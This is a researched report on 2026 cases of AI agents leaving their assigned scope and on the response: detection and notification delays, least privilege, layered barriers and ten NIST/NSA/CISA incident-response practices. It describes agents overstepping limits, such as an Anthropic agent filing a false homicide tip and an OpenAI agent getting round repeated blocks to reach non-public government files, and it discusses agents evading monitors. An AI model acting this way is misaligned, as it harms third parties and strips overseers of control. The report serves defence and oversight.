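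In the Philadelphia case, detection took 72 days and notification took nine, according to dates in the police statement carried by CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. According to ITmedia, Anthropic says it notified the police a day later than the police statement indicates, after finishing its technical checks. Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports that the company met police officials that day, which may explain the difference.

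The Medicare case concerns an Australian government site for statistics on public health spending. An OpenAI agent researching medicine spending got round repeated blocks and reached both public and non-public files, according to the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese. OpenAI says that the material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent first entered the site on 18 June, and that OpenAI discovered this in August and emailed the agency on 10 September.

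| Case | Agent's action | Developer's discovery | Notification | Detection delay | Notification delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| Medicare statistics (OpenAI) | 18 June | August, day not given | 10 September | 44–74 days | 10–40 days |

Johnson also lists Google among the companies whose models hacked real organisations during the summer, citing an incident involving Gemini, but gives no dates from which to calculate either delay.

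Public criticism has tended to merge the time taken to detect an intrusion with the time taken to report it. Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long to inform the government", but the 84 days in the headline are counted from the intrusion, not from OpenAI's discovery of it. The Philadelphia police likewise objected to a two-month delay in "detecting and reporting". Detection took up most of the total in both cases: 72 of Anthropic's 81 days and, even if OpenAI found the intrusion on 1 August, 44 of its 84. Even under a rule requiring companies to notify victims within a day of discovery, both intrusions would have gone unreported for more than six weeks.

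OpenAI still has more to explain about how it reported the breach. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted to Albanese that the company's protocols were "not up to scratch". OpenAI had sent the message to a public mailbox that officials checked once a day, and the agency took another five days to report the breach to Australia's cyber security centre. Using a direct contact would have shortened the notification delay with almost no extra effort.

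The people affected may not know about an incident until the developer tells them. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. In September, OpenAI told dozens of organisations that its models might have bypassed their security controls or disrupted their websites. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that the company expects its review to take months and is dealing with the most severe cases first. OpenAI says most of the activity it has reviewed was routine research. Some organisations may therefore wait months to learn about minor incidents, and the list of known cases from 2026 is probably incomplete.

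### Why limits still reduce harm

Operators do not need to predict an agent's method if they have removed its means of doing serious damage. The security principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its task requires. An agent without a database password cannot misuse that password, whatever its goal. Isolation also removes means of doing damage, and it restores the independence that the rare-event calculation assumes, because agents that can't exchange messages can't recruit one another.

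InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic also relies on the environment, not the model's training, to set hard limits in its own products. The company's experience with human approval supports this approach. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each risky action, and they approved about 93% of the requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but people who approve nearly everything are likely to stop reading carefully.

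Several barriers can be much stronger than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three barriers each have a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the agent can exploit. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If there is also a 1% chance of a shared fault, such as a login that opens all three, the chance of complete failure rises to about one in 100, roughly 80 times as high. Operators therefore gain more from removing what their barriers have in common than from adding another barrier of the same kind.

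Instructions are a weaker limit, but they still help and take almost no effort to add. Stating the scope explicitly nearly eliminated Astra's attacks in one version of AISI's simulation, and OpenAI found that a production harness could reduce attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure more than 100-fold.

Since its October report, Anthropic has combined several of these measures. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, the company has moved some evaluations offline and is repairing or removing training tasks that reward models for working around tool restrictions. It has also extended alignment training beyond coding to web search and computer use. Its new blocking tools stopped every reported case in testing. That is a necessary check, but the company built the tools after studying those cases, so the result is little evidence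 of how they would perform against a new method.

There is therefore strong reason to think that the harm agents cause can be limited, but less reason to think that their behaviour can be controlled. Good barriers can prevent most outside damage even if an agent keeps trying to leave its scope. They help less when the task requires access to the internet or to valuable systems, because an agent given only the access it needs (least privilege) then still has much of the access it could misuse.

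### The ten practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They apply to five stages of managing an incident. The National Law Review calls them the first guidance of this kind for agentic AI from any government body.

| Stage | Practice | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
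| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Least privilege, single-use infrastructure, explicit scope, a strict list of permitted addresses, a way to stop agents quickly |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Severity scores, drills, a channel for outside reports, external auditors, a risk assessment before each run or group of runs |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Checks on the model, harness, machine and network, with decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundary |
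| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Keeping agents away from monitors and logs, and testing the monitors against attack |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserving models, environments and tamper-resistant logs, including actions the system refused |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stopping affected runs automatically, pausing similar agents, replacing exposed credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuilding from trusted copies and proving that the new controls would have caught the incident |
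| Report | 8. Affected parties | Telling everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and sharing timelines and transcripts with their responders |
| Report | 9. Government | Meeting legal duties, then voluntarily sharing incidents and near-misses |
| Report | 10. The public | Publishing information when and where required |

Many of these recommendations are ordinary cybersecurity practice, but the less familiar ones correspond closely to what went wrong in 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to design controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". In early July, OpenAI treated one exploited repository as an isolated software fault, which a developer following that advice would not have done. The agencies also recommend restricting communication between agents to intended channels, and using AI systems to attack-test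 controls only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

Leaders should start or resume a run only when they judge its risk acceptable. During the June alert at OpenAI, however, on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After an incident, investigators should have people verify the important facts and use models from another family to cross-check them, which would reduce the problem of a model assessing others from its own family.

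The seventh practice includes "training-safe recovery", an idea specific to AI. If an incident happens during training, the developer should recover without reinforcing the behaviour that caused it or making later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, penalising the model for mentioning the forbidden action in its reasoning could make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

### What nobody has tested yet

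The agencies built these practices on existing cybersecurity standards and expect new technical solutions to change the details. The individual measures have a long record against human intruders and ordinary software, but not against hundreds of cooperating agents. To test the full set, researchers would have to compare similar agents with and without it, using enough runs to detect rare violations and enough separate groups of agents to detect coordinated ones.

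The agencies leave for future work how to score an incident's severity and how to attack-test agents' controls around critical systems. Without an agreed severity score, companies could treat the same event differently, and their incident counts would remain hard to compare.

Participants at a NIST workshop in May, which drew more than 400 people, identified further gaps. ExecutiveGov reports that conventional monitoring may miss unauthorised agent actions, and that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. Participants suggested containing an agent through its permissions, by withdrawing its credentials everywhere at once. They also noted that an AI system may respond differently under the same conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. NIST plans to revise its incident-response guidance to cover these problems.

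Better visibility could also prevent overreaction. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that responders may shut down far more than necessary if they cannot see why a system acted or how far the damage extends. Its proposed framework therefore evaluates both how well operators can observe a system's behaviour and how precisely they can contain it. If their only option is to shut everything down, operators will be reluctant to act on an ambiguous alert.

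Affected parties have little power to insist that developers follow voluntary practices. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises NIST's guidance for leaving victims exposed. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which could give victims more leverage in contracts and lawsuits. In September, Senator Edward Markey proposed a five-member federal board, without regulatory power, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks.
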